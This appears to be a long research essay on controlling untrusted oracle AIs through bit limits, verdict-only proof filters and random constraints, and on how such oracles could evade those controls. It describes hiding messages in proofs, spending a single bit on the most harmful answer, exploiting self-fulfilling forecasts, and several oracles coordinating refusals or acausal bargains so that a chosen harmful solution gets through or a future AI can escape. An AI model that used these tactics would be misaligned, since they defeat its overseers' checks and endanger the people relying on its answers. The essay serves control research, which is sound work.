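Suppose the questioner limits the oracle to 40 bits, and it uses them all to send part of the password. That leaves 1,024 possibilities for the rest. If the control system shuts down after one wrong attempt, she has about a 0.1% chance of getting in. If it allows unlimited attempts, she gets in after at most 1,024. How well the bit limit works therefore depends on how many attempts the control system allows, which has nothing to do with the oracle.

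People create similar locks when they make plans that depend on the oracle's reply. A company may have a finished factory design, the money to build it and a contractor waiting, so that a "yes" sets thousands of people to work. If the question is whether to switch on another AI system, one bit can start a system that has no limit on its output. MIRI discusses a related objection to AI systems that aim only for a good enough result, which is that they could achieve it by building a full optimiser. A quantilizer avoids this if its distribution of ordinary actions makes building one very unlikely. The questioner can avoid switching on a second AI system by leaving that option off the list.

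### Spending the last bit on the worst fact

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limits on capacity protect people much less when the sender chooses what to reveal. He starts from Lampson's example of a program that leaks a customer's data to the program's owner by hiding it in the bill. The customer has already restricted the bill so that only a few bits can leak.

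Suppose the customer is a clinic, a patient's record contains a million bits, and the program can hide one bit in the bill by making its last digit odd or even. A faulty program that leaks an arbitrary bit of the record will almost always leak something worthless. But suppose the program and its owner can both reason strategically, and both know that one diagnosis would do the patient more damage than anything else in the record. The program can use the last digit to report that diagnosis, and the owner can work out what the digit means. They don't need to agree on the code in advance if the diagnosis stands out clearly enough to both of them. The clinic's guarantee that at most one bit leaks still holds, but the patient has suffered the worst harm the record could cause.

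According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The communicating parties lack the shared knowledge or conventions they would need to single out a harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The third condition is easy to meet when harm requires a large part of the record, such as a complete set of engineering drawings, but very hard to meet when harm depends on one fact. If 1% of patients have the diagnosis, its entropy is about 0.08 bits. The condition starts to fail when the channel's capacity reaches that amount, and a one-bit channel has about twelve times as much.

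Researchers who measure information leaks already knew that the amount leaked doesn't always match the harm done, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges. When they build a model, they usually specify which secrets matter to the attacker. He adds that the communicating systems may work out for themselves which secrets matter. His note contains no experiment, and the evidence he cites is suggestive. In several studies, language models playing coordination games settled on the same conventions without discussing them. He calls the evidence on more elaborate schemes preliminary.

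His argument doesn't contradict the counting bound. If the owner is ready to read the last digit as a diagnosis, even a random digit gives him the right diagnosis half the time. So p was 1/2 from the start, and the bound is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which rules nothing out. A clinic that estimated p at one in a million would have overlooked that the owner was ready to act on the digit.

Schroeder de Witt's argument concerns leakage to a third party, so it applies to oracles only by analogy. In his setting, the customer's opponents are two systems that share an aim. An oracle replies to the questioner herself, who isn't colluding with it and doesn't want to decode a hidden meaning, so it can't rely on her to share a secret convention.

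However, the questioner may supply the convention herself when she writes the list, decides what each entry means and plans for each possible reply. An oracle that understands her plans knows which entry would do the most damage and can use its only bit for that entry, just as the billing program uses its bit for the diagnosis. The analogy is closer if she publishes the replies or logs them where other AI systems can read them, because one of those systems might take the owner's role.

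### Answers that come true because people believe them

An oracle can also do harm with a perfectly accurate reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies. Each company earns a fixed profit if nobody hears a forecast. If the oracle announces a forecast, investors and customers respond, and the company earns 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the announced figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the oracle announces 6.

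Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on these companies as a counterfactual oracle, which learns only from forecasts that nobody reads. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but stayed well above zero on forecasts that people read, because it still predicted what profits would be if nobody read the forecast.

A low-bandwidth oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read its reply, so it has a reason to take their response into account. In the example, a forecast x comes true if x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. If the oracle announced 10.5, its forecast would be exactly right, but the company would have earned 6 without the announcement.

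Each of these companies has only one accurate forecast, so an oracle that aims for accuracy has no choice about what to announce. But some questions have several accurate answers. Suppose a regulator asks whether a bank will fail this month and publishes the reply. If the reply is "yes", depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it is "no", they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either reply would be correct and earn the oracle its full reward. The oracle can therefore use its one bit to decide whether the bank fails, and no one could tell from its record of accuracy that it had done so.

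Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to ask questions for which the reply doesn't change which answer is best. They call such questions top answer preserving. The list L has to include a blank reply, ∅, and the reward R has to satisfy

argmax E(R(o') | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o')),

where o is the reply that the oracle actually gives and o' ranges over the list. The left side is the entry that would earn the most if the oracle stayed silent. The right side is the entry that earns the most when the oracle gives it as its reply. If the two are the same, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same reply as a counterfactual oracle would.

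The share-picking question passes or fails this test depending on how much money the questioner has. The table shows how much five companies' share prices rise over a week if she hears nothing, and how much each rises if the oracle names the company and she buys its shares. A small purchase adds 1 percentage point to the rise and a large one adds 8. Neither affects the other four prices.

| Company | Rise without a reply | If named, small purchase | If named, large purchase |
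|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11%, first | 18%, first |
| B | 4% | 5%, second | 12%, first |
| C | 1% | 2%, third | 9%, second |
| D | −2% | −1%, fourth | 6%, second |
| E | −5% | −4%, fifth | 3%, third |

The question passes with the small purchase because A is the best answer whether or not the oracle speaks, even though her money moves the price. It fails with the large purchase because A would come first if the oracle stayed silent, but either A or B would come first if the oracle named it. An oracle that prefers B for reasons of its own can therefore name B without losing any reward. If her purchase added 16 points, any of the five companies would come first if named, and the oracle could choose the winner.

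To check a question this way, the questioner needs to know how far ahead the best answer is, which is part of what she is trying to find out. But she can limit her own influence. If her purchases are too small to move any price by more than 0.1 percentage points, the question can fail only when the top companies are within that distance of each other.

Passing the test also leaves two risks. It removes the oracle's choice only if the oracle maximises its reward, since a system with other aims could accept a lower score and name B anyway. Even the best answer may be harmful to act on.

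Bengio and colleagues handle self-fulfilling predictions by having a program separate from the predictor choose which prediction to publish. Their system first works out what would follow from publishing each possible prediction. If several would come true when published, the program chooses among them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safest. If none would come true, it can choose the one with the smallest error. At the bank, such a program would publish "no". This works only if the predictor truthfully reports the consequences of each prediction. A questioner who distrusts her oracle can't assume that, and asking about the consequences of every possible prediction would also use more bits than the original question.

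### Lists on which every answer is acceptable

A defender of bit limits can answer all these objections by restricting the questions. Before asking, the questioner imagines acting on each answer on the list, assuming the oracle chose it to hurt her. She removes any answer she would refuse to act on, or drops the question. Under this rule, the engineer may not ask whether to open the dam, and the regulator may not publish a forecast that could cause a bank run.

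If she is right about every entry, the length of the list no longer matters for safety, because even an oracle that picks the worst option picks one she had already accepted. The bit limit helps by keeping the list short enough to check.

This rules out many important questions, but the remaining ones can be very valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 compounds, each of which has passed the safety tests required before a human trial, and exactly one of them cures a disease. Without help, the laboratory would need about 512 trials on average to find it. If the oracle is honest, its 10-bit reply reduces that to one. If the oracle is hostile, the laboratory wastes one trial on a compound it was already willing to test.

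The check has to cover everything that may follow from a reply, not just the action she has in mind. She has to consider who else will see the reply, what she will do if the oracle stays silent, and what the reply could mean when combined with other replies.

She may also make mistakes. Suppose the safety tests overlook a deadly side effect in one compound out of 5,000. A laboratory that picked a compound at random would run a risk of 0.02%. A hostile oracle that knows about the side effects will pick a deadly compound if the list contains one, and by the counting bound the probability of that is at most about 20%. Here the laboratory can estimate p from how often past tests missed a danger, instead of guessing it. If the laboratory cuts the list to 32 compounds, the bound falls to about 0.6%. But if it chooses those 32 at random, the cure will be among them only one time in 32.

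## How can a long answer be built from one-bit replies?

A question often has more possible answers than a safe list has entries. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a questioner trusts messages of up to 5 bits but needs a 10-bit answer. She could ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and another for the last five. Each oracle picks from 32 entries that she considers safe. But the two replies can form any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and she hasn't checked the pairs.

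Suppose a doctor wants a two-drug treatment and asks two oracles to each name one drug from separate lists of 32. She has checked that all 64 drugs are safe when taken alone. If even one of the 1,024 possible pairs is lethal, two hostile oracles can kill the patient by naming that pair.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose changing when the oracles get their rewards. If the questioner can judge the answer only after she has both halves, she has to reward both oracles at the end. Each could then supply half of a message that gets them released, and both would collect more than an honest answer would earn. So they would have her check the first oracle's half, then reward that oracle and shut it down before she starts the next one. An oracle that cares only about its own episode then gains nothing by supplying half of a dangerous message, because its reward is final before the other half arrives.

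Getting a long answer in two parts works only if the questioner can check the first part by itself. Suppose an inspector is looking for a leaking tank at one of 1,024 sites, spread evenly along 32 rivers. She can ask the oracle which river is polluted, test its water, and then ask which of the 32 sites on that river has the leak. A 10-bit password can't be checked in parts, because the lock accepts or rejects only the whole password.

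An oracle tends to be least necessary for questions that split neatly into checkable parts. Without one, the inspector could find the tank in at most 32 water tests and 32 site visits, while someone who has forgotten the password may need 1,024 attempts.

### A filter that releases only a verdict

In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed a way to get answers that a program can check as a whole but nobody can check in parts. The examples in his post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* are a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers) and a physical theory that accounts for a large set of unexplained measurements.

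A filter that released every valid proof would be dangerous, because an oracle could hide a message in its choices about how to write the proof. In the comments on *Contest*, his 2019 call for questions to put to an oracle, Armstrong wrote that he could easily hide messages in formally correct proofs by adding unnecessary steps and lemmas (intermediate results). Even a proof with no padding can hide a message in the order of its lemmas. Twenty lemmas that don't depend on each other can appear in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, which is enough to encode 61 bits.

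Christiano's filter therefore withholds the proof from the questioner. The oracle submits a message inside the box, a checking program tests it, and at a fixed time the filter reports only whether the message was a valid solution. The questioner presses a reward button for "yes" or a punishment button for "no", then destroys the oracle and starts a new one for the next question. Christiano assumes the oracle's overriding aim is to have her press the reward button before the punishment button. He thought this aim would be much easier to build into an AI than human values.

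Under this arrangement an oracle can't obtain a false "yes", because the filter requires a valid solution. An oracle that has no solution therefore can't influence the verdict, but it still receives the punishment, because the questioner can't tell inability from unwillingness. An oracle's only dishonest option is to withhold a solution that it could have submitted. A "no" comes with no proof, so the questioner has to rely on the threat of punishment to deter withholding.

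She also must trust the checking program, which reads whatever a hostile intelligence sends it. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that no such program could be secure, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved in a given formal system. Others answered that the theorem limits programs that search for proofs, while a checker only has to confirm that each line of a given proof follows from earlier lines.

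Ordinary bugs are a more realistic worry. Another commenter estimated that very good code contains about one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 1,000-line proof checker has nearly a 10% chance of containing an error. An entrant in the contest suggested using several different checkers, so that a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them.

### Searching digit by digit

A "yes" verdict shows only that a solution exists. To get the solution, the questioner first finds its length by asking whether there is a solution of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter reports "yes". She then finds the digits from left to right, asking at each step whether some solution of that length begins with the digits found so far followed by a 0. If the verdict is "no", the next digit must be 1.

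Suppose a problem has exactly three solutions, 0110, 1011 and 1100, and every oracle can find all of them.

| What a new oracle has to find | Solutions that qualify | Verdict if the oracle is honest |
|---|---|---|
| A solution of length 1 | None | No |
| A solution of length 2 | None | No |
| A solution of length 3 | None | No |
| A solution of length 4 | 0110, 1011, 1100 | Yes |
| One of length 4 beginning with 0 | 0110 | Yes |
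| One of length 4 beginning with 00 | None | No, so it begins with 01 |
| One of length 4 beginning with 010 | None | No, so it begins with 011 |
| The solution 0110 | 0110 | Yes |

If the oracles answer honestly, the procedure always ends with the shortest solution, or with the first in numerical order if several are equally short. Even if all the oracles would prefer the questioner to receive 1011, none of them can honestly bring that about.

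An oracle can change the result only by refusing to give a solution. Suppose one oracle is asked for a solution beginning with 0 and withholds 0110. The questioner concludes that the first digit is 1, and honest replies to her remaining questions lead her to 1011. Leading her to 1100 takes two refusals, one when she asks for a solution beginning with 0 and another when she asks for one beginning with 10. She can check that the result is a valid solution, but she can't tell that it isn't the first one. The oracle that refuses is punished, and only later oracles can benefit. Christiano at first thought this was enough to prevent refusals, but he later withdrew the scheme because oracles might coordinate.

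The search took eight questions for four digits, matching Christiano's general estimate of two per digit. In his version, the questioner also asks about the digit 1 whenever the verdict for 0 is "no". This takes longer but can expose a contradiction. If she knows that a solution begins with 0, and the verdicts for 00 and 01 are both "no", at least one oracle has refused or failed to find a solution that an earlier oracle found.

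Real oracles may not find every solution that exists, so the questioner gets the shortest one they can find. Christiano admitted that this makes it very difficult to define precisely what it means for the oracles to have no influence. The search also works reliably only if each new oracle can find whatever the previous ones found, which is plausible if they are copies of the same program with the same computing time.

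The main practical problem is speed. Christiano's example is a proof 10 million digits long. At two questions per digit and ten minutes per question, extracting it would take about 380 years.

### A trillion bits in about 80 questions

The questioner can find the length much faster by binary search. She first asks whether there is a solution of at most half the maximum length, and each reply halves the remaining range. For lengths up to a trillion, this takes about 40 questions, because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion. But asking for the digits of a trillion-digit solution one at a time would still take a trillion questions.

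Christiano's faster method avoids this by using random constraints to remove solutions until about one is left. For each constraint, the questioner tosses a coin for every position in the solution to decide whether to include it. She then tosses another coin to decide whether the included positions must contain an even or odd number of 1s. Each solution has a 50% chance of meeting the constraint. If there are N solutions, about N/2^k will meet all k constraints. With 1,024 solutions, ten constraints leave about one.

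Two constraints can be enough for the three solutions in the table. Suppose the constraints determined by the coins are an even number of 1s in positions 1 and 4, and an odd number in positions 2 and 3.

| Solution | 1s in positions 1 and 4 | 1s in positions 2 and 3 | Meets both constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0, even | 2, even | No |
| 1011 | 2, even | 1, odd | Yes |
| 1100 | 1, odd | 1, odd | No |

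Only 1011 is left, and the coins selected it. Different tosses might have selected 0110 or 1100.

The questioner doesn't know N, so she doesn't know how many constraints to use. She therefore draws a long series of them and runs a second binary search, asking each new oracle for a solution that meets the first k constraints. She wants the largest k for which the verdict is still "yes". A solution of a trillion bits can't need many more than a trillion constraints, so this search also takes about 40 questions, which brings the total to about 80. At ten minutes each, they take a little over 13 hours, compared with about 38 million years for the digit-by-digit search.

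For the last question, the filter releases the whole message if it is a solution of the right length that meets all k constraints. This is safe only if the oracle has exactly one such message to send. Christiano wrote that about one or two solutions would remain and that, with care, the questioner could make the chance of error negligible. By a standard result, exactly one remains at least a quarter of the time. To check for a second one, the questioner could ask a new oracle to submit two different solutions that meet all the constraints, with the filter again reporting only a verdict. If the verdict is "yes", she draws new constraints and repeats the second search. Including these repeats, the process takes at most about 200 questions on average.

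### Length and freedom of choice

The last reply may be a trillion bits long, but the oracle can only choose whether to send it. It has as much freedom as an oracle that answers "yes" or "no", and far less than one that can send any valid proof.

| What the questioner receives | Length | The oracle's options | Freedom of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 1 bit | Yes or no | 1 bit |
| Any valid proof with 20 lemmas in any order | Thousands of bits | At least 2.4 × 10^18 proofs | At least 61 bits |
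| The only solution that meets every constraint | A trillion bits | That solution or nothing | 1 bit |

The quantity to limit is therefore the number of messages the oracle could get through the filter, not the length of the message that arrives. A commenter on Christiano's post described the danger as a correct answer in which the oracle has chosen everything but the correctness to harm the reader. Random constraints take those other choices away from the oracle and settle them by coin toss.

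A long reply with only one permitted form is also much more useful than a one-bit verdict. The verdict helps the questioner no more than doubling her computing power would, but a long reply could give her a trillion-bit solution that she might never have found by herself.

The faster method is more fragile, however, because one refusal can give the last oracle a lot of freedom. Suppose there are 2^1,000 solutions and the second binary search covers up to 1,023 constraints. The questioner first asks for a solution that meets 512 of them. About 2^488 solutions do, so an honest oracle would submit one. If it refuses and all the later oracles in the search are honest, the search settles on 511 constraints. The last oracle can then choose from about 2^489 solutions, which gives it 489 bits of freedom. At one bit per character, that is enough to encode almost 500 characters of English. The test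 for two different solutions would reveal the problem, unless the oracle that takes the test also refuses.

Contributors to *Contest* looked for ways to remove the oracle's freedom in answering a single question. Gurkenglas, one of the contributors, suggested that the oracle submit a proof of the theorem and a proof that no shorter one exists. A simple checker would verify both and release only the proof of the theorem. If several proofs tie for shortest, a rule such as taking the first in alphabetical order would remove the remaining choice.

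A commenter had made a similar suggestion under Christiano's post in 2010, and Christiano replied that it would probably demand too much of the oracle. A superintelligence might prove the Riemann hypothesis but be unable to prove that its proof was the shortest. In principle, anyone could confirm that a proof is the shortest by testing every shorter string, but another commenter noted that this becomes impractical beyond a length of about 70 bits, or 2^70 strings.

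Gurkenglas also proposed a more general rule that allows the oracle a small, known amount of freedom. The questioner assigns a default probability to every possible answer. The oracle then submits a program that generates answers at random, along with a proof about its output. The proof must show that the program produces only valid answers and that it makes none of them more than c times as likely as it would be if the questioner drew a valid answer at random using her default probabilities. A checker verifies the proof, runs the program once and releases the result.

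If c is 1, the oracle can decide only whether the questioner receives an answer. Each doubling of c makes the oracle's task easier and gives it one more bit of freedom, as a similar factor does for a quantilizer. Gurkenglas warned against starting at 1 and raising c until the oracle succeeds, because oracles that cooperated across attempts could keep failing in order to get more freedom.

### The 2019 contest

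Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to ask either a low-bandwidth or a counterfactual oracle. Entrants had to specify how long each episode would last and how to score the answer before it ended. Anyone who wanted to use several oracles on one problem had to explain why that would be safe.

Many entries for low-bandwidth oracles used a short reply to direct a long human effort. One entry asked for the most serious bug in a computer program. The oracle would name a line of code and a type of error, and experts would search there and reward the oracle according to how serious the bug was. With a million lines and four types of error, the oracle has 4 million possible replies, or about 22 bits. That is a lot of freedom for one reply, but the questioner uses it only to decide where to look in her own code.

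*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (Armstrong, 2020) reports that two people shared the prize for low-bandwidth questions. Wei Dai proposed asking where to find evidence of the most serious crime that someone was planning or committing. William_S proposed asking for criticism of a plan to build a safe AI. People would list possible lines of criticism, and the oracle would pick one. They would then spend a fixed period pursuing both that line and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its line proved more useful. A reply of only a few bits could leave them with months of their own notes.

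### Sandfort's series of oracles

Another entrant, Sandfort, proposed a way to get long advice from many short replies while almost never scoring one. Armstrong didn't award the proposal a prize, but it addresses a serious problem with Armstrong and O'Rourke's advice to check each part before asking for the next. If a questioner wants 20 recommendations for improving a computer processor, building and testing a processor after each one could take years.

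Sandfort's method turns each low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one, which can earn a reward only if a random device erases its reply before anyone reads it. After an erasure, the questioner picks a random entry l from the answer list L, acts on it and measures its score, R(l). If l matches the oracle's erased choice, the oracle receives R(l).

Sandfort sets the oracle's reward to minus infinity if there is no match. Taken literally, this breaks the scheme when the list has more than one entry, because every choice then has some chance of not matching. Every choice therefore has an expected reward of minus infinity, and the oracle has no reason to prefer any of them. A finite number fixes this. Suppose the reward is zero when there is no match, and a list of four entries has expected scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Each entry has a 1/4 chance of a match, so after an erasure the expected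 rewards are 0.05, 0.225, 0.125 and 0.1. The oracle does best by choosing the entry with the highest score.

The questioner runs these oracles one after another. Each sees the recommendations so far and adds one more. If a reply is erased, she stops the series, builds a processor using the advice she has already received and the entry she drew at random, and measures its performance. With 20 oracles choosing from lists of 32 entries, a complete series carries 100 bits. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of being erased, she has about a 98% chance of receiving all 20 recommendations without scoring any of them.

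Sandfort argued that an answer built this way would be much safer than an equally long answer from one oracle. An oracle whose reply reaches the questioner gets no reward, whatever happens later, so it has no reason to contribute part of a dangerous message. As in Armstrong and O'Rourke's procedure, each oracle's reward is settled before the next one starts.

One weakness of the method is that an oracle has no reason to suggest a change that would improve the processor only after five more changes, because its reward depends on how well the processor works if the series stops at its own recommendation. The recommendations could also be dangerous together by accident. For example, two changes might each improve performance but together make the processor overheat.

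Sandfort's method is also a poor way to train an oracle that learns by trial and error. With 32 entries and a one-in-1,000 chance of erasure, only about one reply in 32,000 earns a score, so the oracle would need a vast number of replies to learn. An oracle that already understands the reward rule and can predict the scores doesn't need this feedback.

### Questions without an automatic check

Christiano's method works only if a program can recognise a valid answer. A person can't replace the program, because she would have to read the oracle's unrestricted messages, which the filter is meant to prevent. The method therefore can't handle most questions about politics, ethics and personal decisions, because nobody can write such a program for them. In *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019), Armstrong reminded entrants that their questions needed an automated way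 to check the oracle's answer.

*The NP genie* (2018), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a less restrictive arrangement in which a genie answers questions only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person who examined it. For example, the genie could give the location of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, and searchers could check it. Aaronson noted that hints of "hotter" or "colder" would be almost as useful, because searchers could use them to find the location by binary search.

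Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected in the comments that people are poor judges of some kinds of evidence. If they ask for a plan to stop climate change, the genie only has to find one that they expect to work, whether or not it is good. He suggested also asking whether some argument would convince them that the plan was a very bad idea. He suspected that, even with such precautions, a hostile oracle was far more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia.

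### Problems whose typical solution is harmful

Taking away the oracle's freedom of choice doesn't help if most valid solutions are harmful. In Christiano's example, almost every substance that cures cancer would also wipe out humanity, so a questioner who picks a cure at random would probably pick a deadly one even if the oracle were honest.

Both versions of Christiano's method also favour short solutions, because they begin by finding the shortest length. The shortest solutions may be far from typical. Suppose the questioner wants a program to run a chemical plant, and her filter checks only that it meets a production target. The shortest programs that pass will probably leave out every safety procedure the filter doesn't test for, even if most longer programs include them. Random constraints don't correct this, because they select a roughly typical solution from only the shortest ones.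 If 1% of all valid solutions are harmful but 90% of the shortest ones are, she has about a 90% chance of getting a harmful one.

To make the filter reject harmful solutions, she would need a program that can recognise harm. For a chemical plant, she could at least require that the temperature and pressure stay below fixed limits in a simulation. But no existing program can predict everything a new drug will do in a human body.

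Mathematical proofs are usually safer, because a typical proof does nothing until somebody uses the theorem. But a commenter on *Contest* pointed out that some proofs might also be dangerous, because proofs correspond to programs. A constructive proof that a certain kind of program exists contains instructions for building one. If most programs of that kind are harmful, a questioner who extracts a typical proof and runs the program it describes takes the same risk as if she had asked for the program directly.

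## What goes wrong if the oracles coordinate?

A single refusal can change the result of Christiano's digit-by-digit search. With the solutions 0110, 1011 and 1100, the last four of the eight questions find the digits. The table shows how those four questions change if the fifth oracle withholds 0110.

| Question | If every oracle is honest | If the fifth oracle refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | Begins with 0? Yes | Begins with 0? No (false) |
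| Sixth | Begins with 00? No | Begins with 10? Yes |
| Seventh | Begins with 010? No | Begins with 100? No |
| Eighth | Begins with 0110? Yes | Begins with 1010? No |
| Result | 0110 | 1011 |

Every verdict after the refusal is true, so the questioner notices nothing. The fifth oracle has given up its reward, the sixth has gained one it would otherwise have missed, and the eighth has lost one.

A four-digit answer has little room for a hidden message, but a proof of ten million digits could contain a threat, an offer or a program. A theorem with one proof of that length probably has many others, which would let an oracle choose one that contains its message.

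### Agreeing without talking

In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued that the oracles could cooperate without exchanging any signals. The idea comes from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide, without talking, whether to stay silent or betray the other. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both betray. If only one betrays, he goes free and the other serves ten. Betrayal shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, so two prisoners who reason this way both serve five years.

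Now suppose the prisoners are exact copies of each other. They will reach the same decision, so they will get either one year each or five years each, and silence is better. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* develops a formal theory that recommends cooperation in such cases. Roughly, an agent should choose as if it were determining the result of a calculation that may also be running elsewhere. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* describes a broader kind of cooperation, in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists.

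Applied to Christiano's search, the objection has four premises:

1. The oracles reason alike, or can at least predict each other.
2. They can settle on one plan without discussing it, because some plan stands out to all of them. One commenter's example was to aim for the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message.
3. An oracle whose question no proof in the plan would satisfy withholds any other proof it has and accepts the punishment.
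4. The questioner ends up with a proof that carries the message, and what she does after reading it is worth more to the oracles than the punishments cost them.

The oracles may well be able to predict each other, because they may be copies of one program. They also learn about each other from the questions they are asked. An oracle that has to find a solution beginning with 10 can infer that the verdict for 0 was "no". If it can find the solution 0110 for itself, it knows that an earlier oracle probably refused and that a plan may be under way.

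The oracles don't need a common goal either. A commenter called nshepperd imagined oracles that want different things: paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons. They could all hold out for a proof that contains the design of an AI that will make some of each. Each oracle would get some of what it wants, though less than it would from an AI devoted to that oracle's goal alone.

### Why Christiano expected no oracle to make the sacrifice

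Christiano replied that he could let the oracles talk as much as they liked, because each one cares most about which of its two buttons the questioner presses first. If an oracle refuses, she presses the punishment button, and no favour from a later oracle can change that.

Another commenter, jimrandomh, added that this isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. The prisoners both prefer mutual silence to mutual betrayal, whereas each oracle prefers that all of them answer honestly. The other oracles can't offer it anything that would make up for being punished.

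Christiano agreed that the paperclips and staples plan would defeat his scheme if the oracles valued a later takeover more than an immediate reward. In his post, he had already considered an oracle that accepts punishment to help a future AI escape, trusting that AI to press its reward button many times afterwards. If the makers couldn't rule out such preferences, they would have to destroy all information about what the oracle wanted, so that no future AI could repay it. The only methods he could think of for doing this involved running the oracle on a quantum computer, and he considered them impractical unless advanced AI was a very long way off.

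Although jimrandomh defended the reasoning, he thought the assumption about preferences was very unlikely to hold. For example, an oracle might expect that taking over the world would let it undo its punishment in a way the questioner hadn't foreseen.

### The bargaining argument

In April 2012 Wei Dai asked Christiano whether he still believed in the scheme, and pointed him to a puzzle called *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. Dai imagines one agent that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. A powerful being uses the millionth digit of pi to decide which of them will control the universe.

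| Millionth digit | Who gets control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Even | The staple-maker | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |
| Odd | The paperclip-maker | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |

Whoever wins gets a universe better suited to the loser's goal. Before they know the digit, both agents would gain by promising to hand over control if they win, because each would exchange a 50% chance of 10^10 objects for a 50% chance of 10^20. Then the paperclip-maker learns that the digit is odd, so it can no longer gain from the deal, and it never made the promise. The staple-maker argues that the paperclip-maker should hand over control anyway, because it would have promised to if asked before it learned the digit.

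Dai suggested that oracles might reason in the same way. Each might commit to cooperating before it looks for a proof, when it doesn't yet know whether it will find one and earn a reward.

Such a commitment could benefit even oracles that care only about their own buttons. Suppose a problem has exactly two solutions, 0111 and 1000, and four oracles each answer one of the questions used to find the digits. If all four are honest, the verdict for 0 is "yes" and the verdicts for 00, 010 and 0110 are "no", so one oracle earns a reward and three receive punishments. If the first oracle refuses and the others are honest, the verdict for 0 is "no" but the verdicts for 10, 100 and 1000 are "yes", so three oracles earn rewards.

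An oracle that doesn't know which of the four questions it will get has a 25% chance of a reward if everyone is honest, and a 75% chance if everyone follows the plan. It would therefore agree to the plan in advance just to earn rewards. If 1000 happens to be the harmful solution, the oracles deliver it even if none of them has any interest in escaping.

Christiano replied to Dai that he had learned a lot since writing the post and that the scheme doesn't work. He also added a note to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* saying that the scheme doesn't work at all. In an earlier note there, he explained the problem he saw with the argument. He wrote that one could use similar logic to claim that a rational AI will always take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he disagreed with.

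In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. Yet players who take only the second usually leave with far more money. An oracle that already has its question is in a similar position. It can only lose reward by refusing to answer, but the kind of oracle that sometimes refuses may get more reward on average.

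The withdrawal doesn't show that a superintelligence would keep such a bargain. Commenters on Dai's puzzle disagreed about what the paperclip-maker should do. Vladimir Nesov, who had argued that it should keep control, later wrote that he no longer knew how to decide such problems, and Dai said he was in a similar position. Christiano continued to work on the question. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes ideas that he and another participant developed in September 2013 about a variant of the puzzle.

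His original argument still holds for oracles that want exactly what he specified and consider only the causal consequences of each choice. But the questioner can rely on it only if she knows how her oracles make decisions, and the scheme was meant to get useful answers from a mind she can't trust.

### Independent oracles and a common answer

Nesov had raised a different difficulty in a comment on Christiano's post. If the oracles choose independently, nothing makes them describe the same proof, so the first digits might come from one proof and the next from another. If they reliably describe the same proof, they aren't independent, and they will pick it by the same criteria a single oracle would have used, so asking 80 oracles is no safer than asking one.

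In reply, jimrandomh pointed out that the search is for a particular proof, the alphabetically first of the shortest ones. Which proof that is depends only on mathematics, so honest oracles would agree without any of them influencing the result, provided that they can all find the same proofs.

This is a good answer to the claim that agreement always gives the oracles influence, but it doesn't help the questioner tell whether they are honest. Dishonest oracles can separately look for "the first proof that contains this message", which also picks out a single proof. Their verdicts will fit together equally well under either rule. She can discover the deception only if somebody finds a shorter or alphabetically earlier proof, and even that wouldn't be conclusive, because the oracles may have missed it.

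The alphabetical rule does make deception harder, because the oracles must refuse at least once for every departure from the first proof. Suppose that including the message makes the proof 1,000 digits longer and that valid proofs exist at every length in between. If the questioner tries each length in turn, the oracles have to refuse 1,000 times before she reaches the length they want. A binary search over lengths of up to a trillion digits would save her time, but it takes only about 40 questions, so the oracles would never need more than about 40 refusals to deceive her.

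### How much influence can refusals give?

Even oracles that coordinate may be willing to accept only a few punishments. No one in the discussion under Christiano's post estimates how much influence this would leave them, but a separate calculation puts an upper limit on it.

Suppose the questioner asks 80 yes-or-no questions according to a fixed rule, and the oracles will make at most r refusals between them. The punishments of oracles that have no solution to submit don't count towards r, because those oracles can't avoid them. Once the oracles have chosen which questions to refuse, all 80 verdicts follow. The number of patterns they can produce is therefore at most

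C(80, 0) + C(80, 1) + … + C(80, r),

where C(80, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of 80. For r = 3, the sum is 1 + 80 + 3,160 + 82,160 = 85,401, and log2 85,401 is about 16.4 bits.

| Refusals the oracles will accept | Patterns, at most | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 81 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3,241 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 85,401 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 25.7 million | 24.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 trillion | 40.8 |
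| 80 | 2^80 | 80 |

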